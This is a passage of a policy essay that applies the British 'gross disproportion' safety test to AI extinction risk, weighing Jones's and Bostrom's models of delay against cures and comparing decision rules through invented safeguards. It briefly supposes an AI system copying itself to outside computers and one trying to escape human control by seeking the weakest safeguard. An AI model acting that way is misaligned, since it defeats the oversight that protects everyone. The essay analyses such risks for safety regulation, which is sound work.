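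As they get richer, each year of life becomes worth more compared with consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain. If utility is logarithmic, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer but have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start in either case.

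In a second model, all the risk comes when people first use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
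| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The case for accepting a high risk of extinction depends mostly on cures for disease. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, extra consumption soon adds very little utility, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one because disease and extinction both take away years of life. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula implies that halving the death rate would justify a 26 per cent risk, even if growth stayed at 2 per cent.

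These figures compare using AI now with never using it. A safeguard usually offers a third option, which is to use AI later at a lower risk, and Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. His second model can be extended to include a one-year wait. With a risk aversion of 2 and AI that halves the death rate, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. So people who would accept a 29 per cent risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year to reduce a 10 per cent risk by about half a percentage point. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, also added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

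### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. If humanity could eventually settle the local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay might last for decades. Since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth more than 10 million years of delay.

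Bostrom thought that people who care mainly about those already alive face a harder choice. They also want to avoid extinction, but someone who dies of old age during the delay gains nothing from the safer technology that follows.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this second view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if

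**(1 − extinction risk) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If people could expect only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Like Jones's figures, these limits compare launching now with never launching.

The surgery analogy leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have the operation, but a developer who launches superintelligence makes the decision for everyone, including healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom recognises that old, ill and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people do. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

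Bostrom then allows for delay. If safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate, the best time to wait is

**delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[initial risk × (old death rate + r) ÷ (old death rate − new death rate)]**

Here *r* is the yearly rate of safety progress, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. The old and new death rates are the yearly rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. The best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20 per cent, and zero if it is 10 per cent.

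In more elaborate versions, the delay is longer if extra years count for less once people have lived for centuries, and shorter if people expect a much better life after launch. Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful once a system is ready, because researchers can then test the system itself. He suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years. He warns that a pause could push work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

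### The break-even for a year's delay

About 61 million people die each year, close to the 170,000 a day that Bostrom gives. If AI would end all deaths, delaying it by a year costs 61 million lives. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion. The smallest cut in extinction risk that justifies the delay is

**deaths caused by the delay ÷ (disproportion factor × people alive)**

With a factor of one, this is about 0.75 percentage points. The figure changes little if the cures take ten years to develop after launch, because a year's delay would still move the end of disease from year ten to year eleven and add another year of deaths.

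| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Smallest cut in extinction risk at a factor of 1 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 percentage points | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.00075 |

If AI would end all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut Hubinger's 10 per cent risk to about 9.25 per cent to be worthwhile at a disproportion factor of one. That seems possible if researchers use the year well. But if a sceptic is right that the total risk is only 0.5 per cent, even eliminating it would not justify waiting a year.

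Short delays matter too. The £5 billion safeguard averts 8,200 expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 70 minutes. If an AI system would end all deaths and the safeguard delayed it by more than 70 minutes, the delay would lead to more deaths than the safeguard averted. If the system would prevent only 1 per cent of deaths, the break-even delay would be about five days.

In the earlier example, the government's ten-year delay of the AI system lowered the total extinction risk from 40 to 25 in 10,000, which averts about 12 million expected deaths. If the system would have ended all deaths, the delay would result in about 610 million deaths, roughly 50 times as many as it averts. If the system would have prevented 1 per cent of deaths, the delay would result in 6.1 million and would be worthwhile. Whether to delay therefore depends on what AI would do for medicine, which the extinction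 figures leave out.

Bostrom's timing formula assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year (1 in 40), more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent. He gets this figure by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, although most people alive today will die later in that period or after it. Putting the actual rate into his formula lengthens the best delay in the 20 per cent example from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because death rates rise as people get older, but for the first decade they would stay much closer to 1 per cent than to 2.5 per cent.

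### Lives, life-years and money

The factor of ten is hard to justify when delay would also cause deaths. It would make a year's delay compulsory even if the delay averted 6.1 million expected deaths from extinction and caused 61 million from disease. The analyst should subtract extra deaths from disease from the safety benefit before applying any factor, just as with extra deaths from pandemics. A supporter of the factor could reply that the developer creates the risk of extinction but did not create cancer, and that the law is usually stricter about harm people cause than about harm they fail to prevent. That may justify some extra weight, but it's unclear why the weight should be ten.

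Wrongly treating deaths from delay as a cost, rather than a loss of safety, also changes how much they count. HSE discounts costs at 3.5 per cent a year but health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent. A death in 20 years therefore counts as 0.5 of a death now if treated as a cost, but 0.74 if treated as a loss of safety. Deaths from delay and deaths from extinction need the same discount rate.

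Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even if AI cures diseases without slowing ageing. Extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person. People who die in a given year are often old, so suppose a cure would give them an average of 20 more years. The break-even for a year's delay then halves, to about 0.37 percentage points.

If AI would give everyone 1,400 more years of life, a year's delay again breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points, because people who die during the delay and people who die in an extinction lose the same long lives. An analyst could easily make the mistake of counting 1,400 lost years for each person who dies of disease but only 40 for each person killed by AI, and so conclude that the delay must cut extinction risk by 26 percentage points.

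People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If AI would give everyone the same long life, a year's delay is in that person's interest if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. For someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 10 percentage points. What people want doesn't depend only on their age, though. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for speeding up AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

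Forgone growth adds less to the cost of delay than forgone cures do. If a year's delay forgoes 10 per cent of the world's £90 trillion output, it costs £9 trillion. With everyone's survival valued at £18.6 quadrillion, as before, a cut in extinction risk of 0.05 percentage points would justify that cost. At the same value per life, preventing 61 million deaths is worth £138 trillion, about 15 times the lost output.

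### What can be recovered later

If AI is delayed by a year, humanity as a whole still gets most of its benefits, including cures, whereas extinction means that nobody ever gets them. But a person who dies during that year loses those benefits permanently, so an analyst who counts only people alive today has already allowed for most of the difference between delay and extinction in the break-even.

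The asymmetry matters much more if future people count, because a delay harms those who die during it, but extinction also prevents everyone who would have come later. The table assumes that AI would end all deaths.

| Lives counted | Smallest cut in extinction risk for a year's delay, at a factor of 1 |
|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.75 percentage points |
| People alive today and those of the next four centuries | 0.12 percentage points |
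| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 1 in 164 million |

If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last four centuries. Even this fairly short future reduces the break-even to about a sixth, assuming the delay doesn't itself make extinction more likely.

Jones found an apparent exception. When he gave more weight to the future, the highest acceptable risk rose to 91 per cent if AI produced infinite consumption and halved the death rate, even with a risk aversion of 2 or 3. Without the fall in the death rate, it dropped to 3.1 per cent for a risk aversion of 2 and 0.9 per cent for 3. The fall in the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much because every future generation would live longer and, in this model, the population would grow faster for ever. But those generations lose the benefit only if people never build the AI. In a simpler example, Jones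 keeps the number of births constant, doubles life expectancy and doesn't discount the future, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. If the same AI were available a year later, almost all of that benefit would remain.

Some critics also doubt that life-years capture what people alive today want. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Someone replied that people do have such preferences but might also want their parents to have happy lives, which favours an earlier launch. In another exchange about the paper, a reader argued that a society should not make such decisions only for people who already exist. A defender of the paper answered that governments usually take an even narrower view and care relatively little about people in other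 countries. But the way governments behave doesn't show that they should ignore future generations.

### Benefits as speculative as the harm

No AI system has ended disease, and nobody can measure the chance that one will, so an analyst who dismisses extinction as speculative can't consistently assume that AI would let people live for 1,400 years. If British law requires a plausible mechanism before a danger counts, a government should require one for a cure too. Both have plausible mechanisms, since an AI system better than people at biology could design drugs or pathogens.

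If the benefits are multiplied by a low probability, the risk should be reduced too, because the two are connected. Jones thinks AI is most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same circumstances in which it could greatly improve living standards. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI becomes powerful enough either to end all deaths or to cause extinction, and otherwise it does neither. Compared with a case in which AI is certain to become that powerful, the expected number of deaths from a year's delay falls from 61 million to 6.1 million. The expected number of deaths that the delay prevents also falls by nine-tenths, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

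Delaying dangerous AI does not necessarily delay cures by the same amount. A system could become able to seize power long before anyone had used it to cure ageing, and clinical trials would take time even if AI found the right drugs at once. Specialised medical AI might also provide some of the cures with much less risk. A safeguard that delayed only the most dangerous systems and left medical ones in use would lead to fewer deaths from delayed cures than a general halt.

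Bostrom agrees that medical progress without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

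## Which decision rules keep the test usable at civilizational stakes?

A regulator who wants to apply the gross disproportion test to extinction has to decide how the size of the harm should affect what a developer must spend. There are five main candidates:

- *Fixed factor*: keep the disproportion factor at ten or less, and let the number of deaths count only in the safety benefit.
- *Unlimited factor*: let the factor rise with severity, without a ceiling.
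- *Limit first*: set a highest tolerable chance of extinction, and weigh costs only once the risk is below it.
- *Fixed budget*: decide how much to spend, then buy the largest possible fall in the risk.
- *Good practice*: rely on established methods and reasoned argument, with numbers only as support.

Three invented safeguards show where these rules give different results. A is the £5 billion safeguard from the earlier examples. B costs the same as A but removes one ten-thousandth as much risk. C costs 100 times as much as A and removes ten times as much risk. The ratios use the same value as before for the survival of everyone alive, £18.6 quadrillion.

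| Safeguard | Cost | Fall in the chance of extinction | Safety benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £5 billion | 1 in 1 million | £18.6 billion | 0.27 |
| B | £5 billion | 1 in 10 billion | £1.86 million | 2,700 |
| C | £500 billion | 1 in 100,000 | £186 billion | 2.7 |

The next table shows what the developer has to do under each rule. The budget and the current level of risk are invented too.

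| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 1 | Must install | May refuse | May refuse |
| Fixed factor of 10 | Must install | May refuse | Must install |
| Unlimited factor | Must install | Must install | Must install |
| Limit of 100 in a million a year, current risk 105 in a million | Must install | May refuse | Must install |
| Fixed budget of £10 billion | Must install | Must install | Can't afford |
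| Good practice | Probably must install | Probably may refuse | Unclear |

### A fixed factor

Regulators who give numbers usually stay close to this rule. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) starts from a factor of 10 for high risks. The US Army Corps of Engineers suggests a factor between 2 and 10, according to *As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) Risk-informed Decision Framework* (Haine, 2015), a staff paper for California's utilities regulator.

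A passes at a factor of one and B fails at a factor of ten, so the choice between one and ten affects only C. C just passes at a factor of three, but if the analyst counts only the human cost of each death, its ratio rises to 3.6 and it fails. The US Department of Transportation's value of a life is roughly four times HSE's. Using it lowers C's ratio to about 0.7, so the developer must install C even at a factor of one.

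This gives both sides an incentive to look for a value that suits their case. Ale and co-authors observe that people often cite a value from one field, such as healthcare, to justify a decision in another, such as dam safety. Haine proposes that the regulator choose the value and the factor together, because the test depends on their combination. Haine thinks using the same value for every operator and every risk matters far more than getting the value exactly right.

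If the disproportion factor never changes, each death counts once. HSE guidance, however, says that for a given benefit, the permitted ratio of cost to benefit rises with the level of individual risk and the severity of a major accident. More deaths then raise both the benefit and the factor. Since the factor stays between one and ten, this double counting can multiply the required spending by at most ten.

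Invented probabilities are a bigger problem. The table shows how far off each safeguard's estimated effect would have to be to change the verdict.

| Safeguard | At a factor of 1 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 times too high | 37 times too high |
| B | 2,700 times too low | 270 times too low |
| C | 2.7 times too low | 3.7 times too high |

At a factor of ten, a large error could change the verdict on C, the safeguard with £500 billion at stake, but not the verdicts on A and B.

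Developers and regulators can also manipulate the ratio by choosing which safeguards to bundle. A and C together cost £505 billion, about 2.5 times their combined benefit, so at a factor of one a developer could refuse the package and avoid installing A. A and B together have a ratio of 0.54, so a regulator could use A to force through B. Testing each safeguard separately prevents both kinds of manipulation.

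Haine describes a similar problem that arises when an operator adds up costs and benefits over many years. Repeating an inspection a day later doubles the cost and removes almost no extra risk. If an operator does this often enough in the early years, its poor cumulative cost-benefit ratio could excuse it from later precautions.

### An unlimited factor

UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the Court of Appeal's remark in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should receive. If that weight keeps falling as the risk grows, the disproportion factor has no ceiling. But the remark could also mean only that a greater risk justifies more spending, which is usually true even at a factor of one because there is more harm to prevent.

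The developer must install B only if the disproportion factor is at least about 2,700. Goose's formula gave a factor of only 111 for extinction, so the developer could still refuse. Raising the death toll to the power of 1.4 gives each death a weight of more than 9,000, which makes B compulsory. If the factor has no limit, the developer must also install a safeguard that costs as much as B and provides a millionth of the benefit.

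The developer would spend £5 billion on B to avert 0.82 expected deaths among people alive today. The same money spent on another safeguard as good as A would avert 8,200.

This rule counts severity twice by design. If the factor rises in proportion to the death toll, an accident that kills ten times as many people justifies a hundred times the spending. The rule is also the easiest to exploit, because someone who wants to sell a safeguard or stop a project can justify it with any effect above zero, without exaggerating a probability.

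Haine points out that demanding no accidents has the same consequence, since it requires either infinite spending or an end to the activity. California's regulator had a "zero accidents" goal, which Haine reads as a call to do as much as possible with the money available.

### A limit first, then the cost test

HSE and ONR combine a limit with a cost test. Koessler and colleagues find the same arrangement in American aerospace and international shipping, and draw on it in their own proposals for AI risk thresholds. Haine explains that the operator must bring the risk down to the limit regardless of cost, though it should still look for the cheapest way to do so. The cost test applies only to further precautions, so the operator leaves the spending needed to reach the limit out of the ratio.

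Suppose the limit is HSE's individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million. The current risk is 105 in a million, and all three safeguards would act on the same year's risk. Only C would bring the risk below the limit, so the developer must install it whatever the disproportion factor. A then passes the cost test and B fails.

If the current risk is 95 in a million, the limit makes no difference, and C again depends on the choice of factor. Nobody can tell a risk of 105 in a million from one of 95, yet the difference could decide whether the developer spends £500 billion. At Hubinger's estimate of over 10,000 in a million a year, the three safeguards together would remove only about 11 in a million, so the developer would have to stop unless it found far more effective ones.

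Severity can affect both the limit and the benefit, but the two effects don't multiply, because the developer applies the limit and the benefit one after the other. Haine argues that limits which fall as the death toll rises reflect society's growing aversion to severe accidents, and that a simple cost-benefit ratio can't reflect it. But the limits in Haine's paper, like HSE's, have a slope of −1, which allows the same number of expected deaths however severe the accident, so they would need a steeper slope to reflect aversion.

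Regulators disagree much more about limits than about factors. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That range is 100,000-fold, compared with tenfold for the factor.

A developer could also exploit the scope of a limit. If it treated theft, misuse and loss of control as separate risks and applied the full limit to each, the total risk could be three times the limit. American regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Haine would instead divide the overall limit by the number of identified threats. This limits the total, but it gives an operator a reason to leave threats off the list, since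 a shorter list means a looser limit for each.

Fixing a limit in advance stops a company from deciding that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate different steps towards a disaster, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so no single assessor controls the total. They also suggest that exceeding a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator instead of stopping automatically. This makes errors less damaging, but the response to exceeding the limit then depends on someone's judgement.

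### A fixed budget

Haine describes a budget rule for gas and electricity companies, in which a regulator decides how much customers' bills can rise and the company uses the money to reduce its combined risks as far as possible. For extinction, the budget could be a share of a developer's spending or of GDP. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP can often be justified, which would mean about £900 billion a year for the world.

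The rule compares safeguards by how much risk they remove per pound. It uses neither a value of life nor a disproportion factor, so it can't count severity twice. Per pound, A removes ten times as much risk as C and 10,000 times as much as B. If all three estimates come from the same theory and are 100 times too high, the order doesn't change. The order can change if only one estimate is wrong, but B's would have to be 10,000 times too low for it to match A.

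The budget causes the strange results. With £10 billion, the developer can't afford C, so it buys A and spends the rest on B if nothing better is available. With £500 billion, it buys C and drops A, because it can't afford both and C removes more risk. With £900 billion, it buys all three. If £500 billion could instead buy 100 different safeguards as good as A, they would remove ten times as much risk as C.

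Someone still has to decide how large the budget should be, and that decision again depends on how bad extinction would be. A budget that is too small excludes safeguards worth far more than they cost, while one that is too large funds safeguards like B. Developers could also label other spending as safety. A developer that had to spend a tenth of its budget on safety could count engineers who make its products more reliable for customers.

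Under present law, a fixed budget suits a government better than a firm, because a firm can't refuse a precaution on the grounds that it lacks the money. ONR also says that a firm shouldn't argue it has done enough by appealing to a fixed national budget, for example by saying that the government has other priorities. It does let firms spread improvements over time, because making too many at once can be dangerous. Haine is more lenient and would let a utility ask for a lower factor if the full test threatened the utility's survival.

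### Good practice and qualitative argument

Inspectors already decide most British cases this way. ONR says a quantitative argument isn't always necessary, even for choosing a disproportion factor. Its order of preference is to avoid the hazard, design the plant to tolerate faults, use passive protection before active and automatic before manual, and limit the consequences of an accident.

To apply this rule, an inspector has to know what the safeguards do. Suppose safeguard A tests whether an AI system can copy itself to outside computers and blocks it if so. B duplicates that block and would usually fail for the same reasons. C moves all the developer's most capable systems to new data centres with no outside connection.

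If other careful developers already use A, an inspector would expect the firm to use it too, without any calculation. The inspector would probably see little point in B. C is attractive because physical separation protects passively, but ONR's order of preference can't be used to judge whether C is worth £500 billion. For hazards with severe consequences, ONR expects firms to go beyond good practice until the cost is grossly disproportionate, so the inspector still needs a rough idea of the disproportion factor.

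According to ONR, people who write standards already weigh costs against risks, so an analyst who adds a disproportion factor to the cost of meeting a standard may count the same caution twice. Qualitative argument avoids false precision about probabilities, but it can be manipulated in other ways. The largest developers could define good practice as whatever they already do, and a confident account of a safeguard can hide how little it achieves.

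### Numbers against judgement

Some engineers think calculation can do much to guide safety decisions. Thomas and Jones present the J-value as a source of objective advice on safety spending. Haine hopes ALARP calculations will reduce utilities' reliance on subjective judgement, and would ask experts to fill gaps in the data.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), by Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, applies this approach to an AI system that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It tests the system on 246 images and compares three options: human inspection, full automation, and a hybrid in which a person checks any weld that the system classifies as having one of the more serious defects. For a sound weld, the hybrid costs about £44, compared with £350 for human inspection. For a cracked weld, the hybrid costs more, at £3,441 on average compared with £1,350,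 because the system sometimes misses cracks. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper than human inspection when more than about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculated how much further testing of the system would be worth. Testing on 100 images of welds with one type of defect was worth at most £5,107. They consider the risk as low as reasonably practicable when further testing would cost more than it is worth, which is in effect a disproportion factor of one.

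Even this example assumes, among other things, that human inspectors never make mistakes. But the system's error rates come from tests on real welds, and there is no sample of extinctions on which to test a safeguard. Di Francesco and colleagues also quote a review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that banks' mathematical sophistication had provided "false assurance" instead of containing risk.

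Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, and warn that a single risk score can look more precise than it is. Feakins and colleagues report that safety engineers and AI alignment researchers both accept qualitative arguments, and that the vast majority of safety cases for AI alignment are qualitative. They expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for general-purpose AI. They think aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, not merely because planes don't crash in tests.

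Numerical estimates also work badly for threats from an "intelligent adversary" who plans attacks deliberately, which is why ONR doesn't use its risk framework for security decisions. An AI system trying to escape human control would be more like such an adversary than an equipment failure, since it could look for the weakest safeguard.

Qualitative arguments also have critics. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, but accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer has already decided.

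Ignoring probabilities can also make rules too strict. Koessler and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so. The same problem arises with B. It lowers the chance of extinction, and an engineer could describe exactly how, but only an estimate of the size of the effect shows that B is a poor use of £5 billion.

ONR warns that overly pessimistic assumptions about a severe accident may lead analysts to conclude wrongly that no further precaution is worthwhile. An analyst who assumes that a superintelligent system would defeat any safeguard would make the same mistake. The analysis would assign every safeguard a benefit of zero, so the developer could refuse them all.

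One compromise is to use the numbers to check which decisions would change if the estimates did. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. Suppose credible estimates of each safeguard's effect range from a tenth to ten times the figures used here. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer must install A and may refuse B across the whole range. Whether it must install C depends on which estimate is used, so the regulator would have to rely on the engineering argument for spending £500 billion.
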